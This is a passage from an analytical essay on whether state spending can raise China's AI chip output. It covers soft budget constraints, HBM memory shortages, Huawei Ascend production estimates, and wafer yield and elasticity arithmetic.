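The bank's project from earlier shows how a purchase differs from a rescue. It costs 2 in all and returns 1.5 in money. Suppose a government pays for it and also values the security it brings at 0.7. The total value is 2.2, so the government would fund the project even if it knew everything at the start. The accounts show a loss of 0.5, but the government got what it wanted. Now suppose it values the security at only 0.2. The total is 1.7, which is less than 2, so a fully informed government would never have begun. Once it has spent the first 1, however, it will still pay the second, which is what makes its budget soft.

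Analysts who say Beijing will pay any price usually mean that it is making a strategic purchase. The leaders CSIS and Harjani describe know that domestic chips cost more and have chosen to pay for them. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model of soft budget constraints, the lender keeps funding a project it wishes it had never started. An outsider would see a government that keeps paying for a money-losing project in both cases.

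### Waste and the choice of projects

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what China's money will buy. If Beijing is making strategic purchases, its officials choose projects that serve its aims. They can compare suppliers, pay for working chips, and drop projects that don't deliver. The chips will be expensive, but higher spending should bring more of them, up to the limit set by physical inputs.

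With soft budgets, managers have more influence over which projects go ahead. Managers with weak plans come forward because they expect a rescue, and nobody has much reason to keep costs down. Guriev (2018) argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that bureaucrats who supervise failing state firms would rather keep them going and gamble on a recovery than expose their own failure by admitting the loss. If he is right, a forecaster can infer little from a chip factory's survival about whether it works. Announced spending would also overstate future output, because some of the money goes to projects that will never make many chips.

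Strategic purchasing can create soft budgets. Suppose the government values the security from its first advanced foundry at 0.7 and knowingly funds it. A second, similar foundry adds only 0.1 in security because the country already has one, so its total value is 1.6, too little to justify starting it. But its managers have seen how much the government wants chips, so they expect a rescue, and if they can get the first payment, they will probably get the second. Document No. 8's support for chip projects in general would encourage this.

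State support for YMTC, China's most advanced maker of flash memory, is harder to classify. The United States put the company under an almost complete export ban in December 2022, and press reports said the ban hit it hard at first. By autumn 2023 it was confident enough to restart advanced production. CSIS cites reports crediting government subsidies, Dutch and Japanese equipment, American machines YMTC had bought earlier, and better Chinese tools. YMTC therefore needed machines as well as money. The subsidies resemble a rescue because they helped a company already in trouble, but the government had wanted a domestic memory maker for years, which looks more like strategic purchasing.

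CSIS found that after 2018 China directed its chip subsidies towards ending its dependence on foreign suppliers rather than towards more profitable opportunities. That aim can conflict with making as many AI chips as possible. A foundry that installs a Chinese machine instead of a better foreign one may make fewer working chips this year, and a government that wants independence may accept that. A forecaster who assumes that all of Beijing's chip money goes towards maximizing compute will therefore overestimate how much compute China will have.

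The same aim should make the spending more durable. If Beijing only wanted compute, it might cut back once Washington let it buy better American chips. CSIS judged that by 2021 Chinese leaders had concluded they could never trust the United States on chips. The government has continued to encourage firms to avoid American chips since Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026, which fits that judgement.

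### What the state's money can settle

The argument requires only that Beijing be willing to pay the actual bill, not any price. In a 2023 estimate, CSIS assumed that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and charged $10,000 for each, about what Apple had paid TSMC. Buying the whole output would then cost $4.2 billion a year. That September, Reuters reported that China was preparing a new $40 billion chip fund.

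Yield does not appear in that sum, because the buyer pays for each wafer however many of its chips work, but it does change the cost of a working chip. At CSIS's figure of 550 phone chips per wafer, each working chip would cost about $18 if they all worked, $36 at the 50% yield that its industry sources reported, and $61 at 30%. SMIC's wafers probably cost more to make than TSMC's, but even at $30,000 each the annual bill would be $12.6 billion. A large state that treats chips as a security priority could pay these costs for years, even though they might ruin a company.

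The losses may also be smaller than sceptics supposed. In *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* (Zhang and Schneider, 2023), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis rejected claims that only 10% of SMIC's new phone chips worked. He said the wiring looked straight under the microscope and different phones with the chip performed much alike, which suggests a well-controlled process. He had also heard that SMIC's defect density was about twice TSMC's, though he called that hearsay. His remarks were about a small phone chip, not a large AI die.

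Beijing's commitment has limits. After the October 2022 controls, it reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in extra chip subsidies, but in January 2023 Bloomberg's sources said the plan was on pause. A government with no limit on its spending would have had little reason to pause it. But covering SMIC's losses on advanced wafers would take a small fraction of that amount, so the pause is weak evidence that Beijing would be unwilling to cover them.

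If Beijing is willing to cover those losses, the cost argument fails. Low yield makes each working chip expensive, but the expense no longer stops the factory from making it. This holds whether Beijing pays through a strategic purchase or a rescue. A fixed subsidy may not be enough, because it runs out if yields are worse than the government planned.

Capacity still limits a buyer who will pay any price. CSIS's figure of 35,000 wafers a month was SMIC's planned 7 nm output. An industry source told CSIS in 2023 that SMIC was then processing that many wafers on its 14 nm and 7 nm lines together, with about a third at 7 nm. At $10,000 a wafer, the planned output would have cost $4.2 billion a year, but a buyer could have had all the actual 7 nm output for about $1.4 billion. The other $2.8 billion would have bought no more 7 nm wafers until SMIC installed more machines or moved some over from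 14 nm. Culpan's four-engine analogy has the same limit. An aircraft maker can add engines only if it can get them, and each extra DUV exposure takes time on a machine that SMIC may not be able to replace.

In a September 2023 conversation with Zhang and Schneider, Patel compared the supply chain to a 200-piece puzzle. If foreign governments remove a few pieces, China can pay to replace them. If they remove a hundred, he thought replacing them would take too much engineering, time and capital. He believed at the time that they had removed only a few. Since then, the Dutch government has restricted more DUV machines and the United States has cut off legal sales of HBM, so China has more pieces to replace. A forecaster who accepts Beijing's commitment should therefore no longer treat the chips' losses as a reason to lower the output estimate, but should still count the wafers, the memory and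 the share of dies that work.

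## The view that scarce inputs set the limit when money does not

Kornai expected a firm with a soft budget to be limited by scarce physical inputs rather than money. Its managers want to expand and do not fear losses, and higher input prices do not deter them because someone else will cover the cost. Their demand for inputs is therefore almost insatiable, and production grows until it meets a physical bottleneck. Several analysts of China's AI chips hold a modern version of this view, accepting that Beijing will pay but expecting output to stay small because China lacks high-bandwidth memory.

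### Shortage beside idle capacity

Kornai called an economy of this kind resource-constrained and contrasted it with the demand-constrained economies of the West. In a demand-constrained economy, a typical factory has spare machines and would make more if customers ordered more, so a subsidy to buyers raises output. In a resource-constrained economy, the factory already has more orders than it can fill. A new order lengthens the queue or takes materials from another customer, and total output stays the same.

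Some inputs still go unused in such an economy, because producers need them in fairly fixed proportions. A builder with bricks for ten houses and window frames for four can finish only four houses, which leaves the bricks for the other six unused.

Managers who face shortages hoard inputs because they cannot count on the next delivery, and each hoard makes the input scarcer for everyone else. They also use worse or more expensive inputs when the right ones are unavailable, which Kornai called forced substitution. The builder might use boards in place of half the windows and finish eight dark houses. Similarly, SMIC uses repeated DUV exposures because it cannot get EUV machines.

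China's AI chip industry had both unused inputs and stockpiles in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs. But they put Huawei's output at 805,000 chips, because it lacked memory for more. They wrote that enough memory would have raised output to 1.175 million, so the unused dies were enough for between 370,000 and 700,000 chips. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the US Entity List, but it was still not on the list in September 2025.

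### Whether higher prices can end a shortage

Kornai's critics deny that soft budgets cause shortages. Bajt (1991), in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon*, objected that Kornai had applied different price rules to firms that buy inputs and firms that sell them. Every firm does both, so Bajt thought the distinction was untenable. He blamed most excess demand on governments that wanted fast growth and started more investment than their economies could supply. He also argued that firms ordered too much because they could not rely on deliveries.

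Bajt's account fits China's stockpiles well. But a company with a hard budget would also have had reason to buy HBM and machines before the controls tightened, though it might not have been able to afford as much.

Popov and Sundaram (2020) raise a simpler objection in *Myths of Soft Budget Constraints*. If prices are free to move, the price of a scarce input rises until buyers want only as much as is available. Soft budgets therefore produce queues and empty shelves only where the state also holds prices down. They add that socialist governments rescued selected firms and industries, not all of them. Popov's longer paper, *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies* (2020), supports the claim about selective rescues with Soviet figures. The budget deficit was only 1–2% of GDP in 1980–85, and inflation stayed below 5% until 1987, even counting the hidden inflation that builds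 up behind fixed prices. He thinks general rescues would have pushed both much higher.

These figures describe the whole Soviet economy, and most of the price data concern consumer goods. A state can balance its budget by taxing profitable firms and still rescue every loss-making factory it cares about. The selective support Popov describes is also the kind that matters for China, where the question is whether a few chipmakers can count on state support.

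Soft budgets may also give a state a reason to hold prices down. Qian (1994), in *A Theory of Shortage in Socialist Economies*, assumes that a state bank cannot commit to dropping bad projects, and that firms and households want the same good. At a price high enough to end the shortage, too many bad projects would still start and take goods from households. The state may do better to keep the price low and accept the shortage.

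China lets the price of scarce AI hardware rise, as the recent increases for AI chips and the high price of smuggled HBM show. Popov and Sundaram are right that scarcity can take the form of high prices. A high price normally allocates the existing supply to the buyers who will pay most and encourages producers to make more. But sanctions block much of the second effect, because SK Hynix cannot legally ship HBM to China, however high the price there.

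Suppose Chinese firms have 4 million HBM stacks and each accelerator needs eight, so they can build 500,000 accelerators. If the price of a stack triples, the stacks go to the buyers willing to pay the most, but the total is still 500,000. If the higher price also leads smugglers to bring in another 800,000 stacks, the total rises to 600,000. A forecaster needs to know how much extra supply a higher price brings, but not whether the situation counts as a shortage in Kornai's sense.

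### Counting Huawei's chips by their memory

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei applies this reasoning to the whole Ascend line. Its median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much faster chips. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the upper end of the study's uncertainty range, the figure is 6%.

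The study treats HBM as the binding constraint, so it calculates how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

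The first figure is Huawei's own plan, as Tom's Hardware reported it. The stockpile figure starts from the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms had collected by the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but if one package in five failed, Huawei used up 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work. The study then adds 150,000 because Huawei used smuggled HBM in place of part of the stockpile in 2025.

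The smuggling estimates are the weakest. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It assumed that all revenue above their usual level came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte, and called the result highly speculative. Without any smuggling in either year, the total would fall by 230,000 chips, or about 15%.

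For Chinese HBM, the study relies on wafer estimates from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). They believe CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assigns three-quarters of CXMT's HBM to Huawei in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

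Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as rates that CXMT reaches only in December, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. A forecaster who took 30,000 wafers as the average for the year and ignored the delay would have predicted nearly a million 950DTs for 2026 instead of 240,000.

Even 240,000 may be too high, because it requires almost a million working HBM stacks. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. If none of the Chinese HBM arrived in time, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by 16%.

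The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This only partly supports Epoch AI's total, because half of that total already comes from Huawei's reported plans.

Huawei's outlook is worse once the foreign stockpile runs out. With Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Nvidia would make over 20 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit, so a shortage of logic dies or packaging would lower Huawei's figures further.

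A steady 1% of Nvidia's total still allows fast growth, because Nvidia is growing too. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 are worth about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and the model's figure for 2028 is around 1 million, about eight times as many. A forecast of how much compute China will have should use those totals rather than the ratio, which measures China's position relative to Nvidia.

The ratio also depends on the measure. In total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read and write data, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The causes of the gap in computation also change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much HBM but to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte, mainly because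 its chips improve faster than Huawei's.

### Memory or wafers

Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced SMIC's wafers as the main limit. They expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies with no more than 20,000 wafers a month. They estimated that Huawei could build over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 without foreign HBM, because they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks.

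They also pointed out that in trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That suggests Beijing considered memory the scarcest input, though negotiators may also have asked for what they thought they could get.

The two similar estimates of Chinese HBM, 250,000–300,000 chips from Patel and colleagues and 240,000 from Epoch AI, both rest on SemiAnalysis's work on CXMT, so they should not count as independent findings. Industry reports provide separate support. Reuters' sources, cited by Popa, say that Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise output. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand.

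At the same event, Huawei brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Releasing a design earlier does not increase the supply of memory or wafers. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, warned in an interview with the state-run Global Times that a new chip architecture is not enough "if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up" (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

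The competition among Chinese chip designers for SMIC's 7 nm capacity suggests that wafers limit output. But the limit could be wafers for some firms and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for others. Huawei has privileged access to SMIC and may run out of memory first, while a small designer may get too few wafers to need much memory. In that case, more HBM would raise Huawei's output but do little for the small designer.

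### Huawei's substitute for HBM

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. Its output is probably higher, mainly because the Ascend 950PR does not use HBM, though Huawei also had some foreign HBM left. The team had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale, but Huawei planned to use it in half of its 2026 chips.

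The substitution works because a language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. During decode, it writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's parameters each time, so memory speed limits it. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, and Huawei sells the chip for prefill. The 950DT combines the same logic dies with the scarce HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second.

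Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses LPDDR, the memory used in phones, which CXMT already made in large volumes. It infers this partly from a picture said to show the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

This is forced substitution, but Huawei's engineers limited the harm by using the worse input where it matters least. At about half an H100 each, the 750,000 chips provide roughly 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. That unit measures only arithmetic performance, so a 950PR counts the same as a 950DT, whose memory is two and a half times as fast. Forecasters who overlook substitution will predict too few chips, but they will overrate what the chips can do if they only add up H100-equivalents.

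Huawei could make this substitution again, although its published plans through 2029 show no sign of it. Prefill chips are of limited use without decode chips to finish the answers, so each further batch would probably be worth less. Firms that aren't under sanctions make substitutions too. Nvidia has the largest HBM allocation in the world, yet it is considering versions of its 2028 flagship with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, down from the terabyte that early reports suggested.

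### Paying any price for memory

Epoch AI also worked through two extreme cases, which show what would limit a buyer with unlimited money. In the first, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. Its output rises from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative.

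Beijing could afford the $40 billion, which comes to about $4,000 of memory for each additional H100-equivalent. If smugglers charged three times as much, the bill would be $120 billion. That is less than the $143 billion subsidy plan that Beijing reportedly considered, though the plan's total was not an annual sum.

Finding the memory would be much harder. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia buys 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, 11 times what Chinese makers supply to Huawei. Ten times Huawei's domestic supply would therefore be about 40% of world output. Only three companies outside China make HBM in quantity, and they would almost certainly notice if that much were diverted. Epoch AI considers a flow of this size implausible.

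Even a much smaller flow of smuggled HBM, equal to what Huawei could buy at home, would roughly double its output in 2028. That would take about 4% of world production and cost about $4 billion at the same price. Wang and colleagues believe that some Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM through offices or partners in third countries. One method is to ship it inside partly assembled modules and remove it in China. Willingness to pay can therefore change a forecast of Chinese output considerably, even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

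In the second case, which concerns domestic production, Epoch AI supposes that Chinese makers process 2 million wafers a month of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, by the end of 2030. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million. If 30% of the 2 million went to HBM, China would have 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

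This estimate is rougher than the others. It assumes that in 2030 Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications it has not published, and that each chip carries 384 gigabytes of HBM. With less memory per chip, Huawei could build more chips, but it would need more logic dies, and SMIC's wafer supply might become the limit. Still, 12–18 million chips is 14 to 20 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so the memory limit, which money could not remove in 2026, may be much looser by 2030.

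### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

Money explains part of China's HBM shortage. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and use under a tenth of them for HBM. Ordinary DRAM has a higher profit margin and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer, so CXMT would have to charge more than three times as much per bit for HBM to earn the same revenue per wafer. The worldwide memory shortage has raised prices so much that CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from ordinary memory.

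CXMT has mostly pursued profit. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) on production lines and research but did not mention HBM. Beijing could pay CXMT to give up some of its ordinary memory production, or order it to. Wang and colleagues already include government pressure in their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028.

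Redirecting wafers would not be enough. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its capacity, but noted that it had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines. CXMT also loses most of what it makes, with Wang and colleagues modeling yields of 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking them eight high, or about 25% overall. They expect lower yields for taller stacks.

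*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to China's memory shortage and restrictions on equipment imports. According to Popa, the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described the first small quantities as a milestone that could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips. A company that can profitably sell all the ordinary memory it makes gives up profit by making low-yield HBM3E instead, at least for now. CXMT may want practice for a future market, or it may be responding to the state.

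Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins could make each stack faster, but Huawei would still need someone to manufacture the stacks.

### What money can expand, and how soon

A state that spends freely can expand its power supply fastest and its lithography capacity slowest. The entries below are judgements about how much of each input it could add from the end of 2026 with the current controls in place.

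| Input | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Enough for all the chips | Enough | Enough |
| Packaging | Some new lines | A large expansion | Little limit, except on stacks of several logic layers |
| HBM | Little, apart from smuggling | Several times present output | Ten times or more |
| Engineers | Individual specialists | Teams that can run known processes | Some teams that can develop new ones |
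| Lithography | Machines already in China | Little beyond those machines | Depends on Chinese-made machines |

Power is a small problem at this scale. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips used 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a year's output would need 3 gigawatts. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year, though connecting a particular data centre to the grid can still take time.

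Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience packaging chips for foreign customers. Epoch AI found that American controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding and aligning dies. Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The controls do cover equipment that fills the tiny vertical connections with metal, and this equipment matters more as manufacturers stack more layers.

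HBM is the next constraint because China has the wafers and can get many of the tools, but needs time to install them and improve its yields. Wang and colleagues doubt that CXMT can expand much faster than it already plans to, because memory factories take a long time to build. Since it takes five months to get from wafer to accelerator, most of the HBM in chips sold during 2027 will come from lines that already exist or are under construction.

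Engineers are harder to rank among the scarce inputs. A company can hire a specialist in months but needs years to build a team that can solve problems nobody has written down. CXMT began with patents and 2.8 terabytes of documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Wang and colleagues give more credit to the people CXMT hired, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors and knew which of its designs would work in mass production. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked at CXMT too. Even with this help and patient state investors, CXMT took from 2016 to 2025 to make its first annual profit.

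Lithography is last because the best machines come from a few foreign companies whose governments control the sales. Money helped while the sales were legal. Patel and colleagues describe how Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to rush in orders. SMIC can keep increasing its wafer output while it still has such machines to install. After that, more money will do little until Chinese toolmakers can supply replacements. Epoch AI does not expect them to replace the most advanced machines before 2030.

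ASML still maintains its machines in China. If the Dutch government forbade this, the machines would gradually produce less, however much SMIC offered to pay. For now, Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use all of SMIC's advanced chipmaking capacity, so a forecast of Huawei's output for 2027 should depend mainly on HBM, while a forecast for 2031 should depend much more on lithography.

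## How many working chips extra money buys

The cost argument and the capacity argument both rest on the fact that many of the dies on a wafer fail. Arithmetic on a single wafer shows why these failures add fairly little to the cost of an accelerator but can sharply cut how many accelerators a country makes.

### Dies per wafer and yield

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so the dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

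*dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the partial dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and 665 mm² dies, about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80 dies. Morgan Stanley's figure for these dies was 78. For 400 mm² dies, about the size of those in the Ascend 950, the formula gives 143.

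The simplest yield formula assumes that flaws land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die. The chance that a die escapes them all then follows the Poisson distribution:

*yield = exp(−A × D)*

*D* is the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre, and *A* is now in square centimetres. At a density of 0.2, a 4 cm² die has 0.8 flaws on average, and the chance that it has none, which is its yield, is exp(−0.8), or 45%. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so an 8 cm² die would have a yield of 20%.

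The example below uses densities of 0.2 and 0.5 defects per cm². *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives a value of 0.09 for 7 nm technology. Press reports put the 910C's yield at 20% and later at nearly 40%, which implies densities of about 0.24 and 0.14 if the reports counted single dies. Sam Wang's yield figure of 36% for a 5 nm-class phone chip would imply a density of about 0.7 on a 140 mm² die. A density of 0.5 is therefore pessimistic for SMIC's older 7 nm process, but not for a new process.

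### The same wafers at two defect densities

Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and SMIC processes 20,000 of them a month for AI chips. Both numbers are assumptions.

| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die | Good dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 0.2 | 45% | 64 | $160 | 15.4 million |
| 665 mm² | 0.2 | 26% | 21 | $470 | 5.1 million |
| 400 mm² | 0.5 | 14% | 19 | $520 | 4.6 million |
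| 665 mm² | 0.5 | 4% | 3 | $3,500 | 0.7 million |

The buyer pays $2.4 billion a year for wafers in every row. From the top row to the bottom, the cost of a good die rises 22-fold and the number of good dies falls by the same factor.

The rise in cost matters less than it seems to, because accelerators sell for such high prices. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), and the older 910C sold for more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400). Even at a 4% yield, the two dies in a 910C cost about $7,000, less than half the selling price.

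The result depends on the wafer price. If SMIC's wafers cost $30,000, a pair of dies in the bottom row costs $20,800, and Huawei would lose $4,400 on each 910C before paying for memory or packaging. An ordinary company would stop production at that loss, but a state could cover it for the whole year's output, about 345,000 accelerators, for $1.5 billion.

It would still have only 345,000 accelerators. At a density of 0.2, the same wafers would hold enough good dies for 2.5 million.

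The dies-per-wafer formula also provides a quick check on published claims. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies even if every one worked, so Patel and colleagues must mean millions a year.

### Clustered flaws and spare cores

Flaws tend to cluster, so ten flaws can ruin a single die instead of ten. The Poisson formula doesn't account for this, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the formula "badly pessimistic" for large chips.

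Engineers commonly use two corrections. *Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-sized chips, uses Murphy's formula, in which yield is [(1 − exp(−AD)) ÷ AD]². *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, uses the negative binomial formula, (1 + AD ÷ c)^(−c). A smaller *c* means more clustering, and as *c* grows, the yield approaches the Poisson value.

For 400 mm² dies at a defect density of 0.2 per cm², the choice of yield formula hardly matters. The yield is 45% with Poisson, 46% with the negative binomial formula at *c* = 10, and 47% with Murphy's. For 665 mm² dies at 0.5 per cm², the same formulas give 3.6%, 5.7% and 8.4%, or three, five and seven good dies per wafer. A forecast based on a very low Poisson yield could be too low by half.

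Designers can also make a die that works despite some flaws. An AI die consists largely of identical cores, and a manufacturer can switch off broken ones. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore counts a die as working if enough of its cores work and can communicate with each other.

Accepting dies with a few faulty cores can greatly increase the number of usable chips. Suppose a 400 mm² die has 20 cores of 16 mm² each, plus 80 mm² of shared circuits that must be free of defects. At 0.5 defects per cm², all 20 cores and the shared circuits work on 14% of dies. If Huawei accepts any die with working shared circuits and at least 18 working cores, the share rises to 54%. The wafer then yields 77 usable dies instead of 19, each with at least 90% of the full speed. This requires no extra wafers or machine time.

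Reports of chip yields seldom specify whether the figures include partly defective dies that can still be used. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a CSIS estimate that 20% of SMIC's 7 nm chips are "fully functional", so Huawei may be able to sell some of the rest at a lower speed. But if a reported yield already includes repaired dies, adding a correction for spare cores will overstate output.

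### What smaller dies gain

Huawei's move from 665 mm² to 400 mm² dies sacrifices some speed per accelerator to make many more of them. Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and its totals imply about 0.8 of an H100 for a 910C. With no packaging losses and a density of 0.2 defects per cm², one wafer makes 910Cs worth about eight H100s or 950s worth about 16. At 0.5 defects per cm², the 910Cs are worth about one H100 and the 950s about five.

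Those comparisons hold the defect density constant, but the 950 uses N+3, SMIC's newer and harder process. If the older process has a defect density of 0.2, N+3 could have a density of up to 0.37, almost twice as high, before a wafer of 950s provided less compute than a wafer of 910Cs.

Smaller dies also need more memory per wafer. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a wafer of 910Cs takes about 1,350 gigabytes of HBM, while a wafer of 950DTs takes about 3,100, even with the smaller memory option of 96 gigabytes each. When HBM is the scarce input, Huawei can't use much of the gain from smaller dies unless it pairs them with slower memory, as it does in the 950PR.

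Huawei's plans partly reverse the saving in silicon. The company projects that performance will double with each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only 20%, and says that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both. If the whole gain came from denser transistors and extra silicon, each 970 would need 3.3 times as much working silicon as a 950, or nearly seven dies of 400 mm². At the same yield, a wafer of 970s would then provide only about 20% more compute than a wafer of 950s. Multiplying today's number of accelerators by the speed of the future chip would therefore overestimate how much compute China can make from its wafers.

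### The elasticity of output to spending

The elasticity of output to spending is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in spending. An elasticity of 1 means 10% more money buys 10% more compute, and an elasticity of zero means the extra money only raises prices or adds to someone's profits.

The elasticity for Chinese AI chips depends on what the state pays for. All the examples below except the grey-market row start from an assumed 20,000 wafers a month at $10,000 each. The grey-market row starts from current spending on accelerators. The other costs and responses are also assumptions.

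| Use of the money | Extra spending | Extra output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay double for the same wafers, with no spare machines | 100% | None | 0 |
| Pay 22% more per accelerator, which draws in 5% more through grey-market memory | 28% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Move 10,000 wafers a month from phone chips, at double the price | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Build a $10 billion factory that doubles capacity after three years, counted over five years | 123% | 40% | 0.3 |
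| The same factory, counted over ten years | 112% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Spend $500 million on a redesign from 910C-sized to 950-sized dies | 21% | 94% | 4.5 |

The 22% in the grey-market row is based on a Reuters report that the price of a 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during 2026 as HBM became more expensive. The 5% response is a guess, and nobody outside the trade knows how much extra memory the higher prices attracted.

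One buyer's extra chips can come from stock meant for other users instead of new production. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chip designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 accelerators this year, according to one of Reuters' sources, and diverted some that it had set aside for its own use. ByteDance's purchases responded strongly to its demand, but the diverted chips added nothing to China's total. A forecaster who estimated the national elasticity from ByteDance's orders would therefore get far too high a number.

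The fastest way to add a lot of AI chip capacity is to switch wafers from phone chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would produce tens of millions of chips a year if SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend dies. They expect SMIC to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. At that volume and a defect density of 0.2, the formulas give about 20 million good 910C dies a year, so the estimate holds only if Ascend dies take all of that capacity and "chips" means dies rather than finished accelerators. Once the phone wafers have been switched, the elasticity falls back towards zero until new machines arrive.

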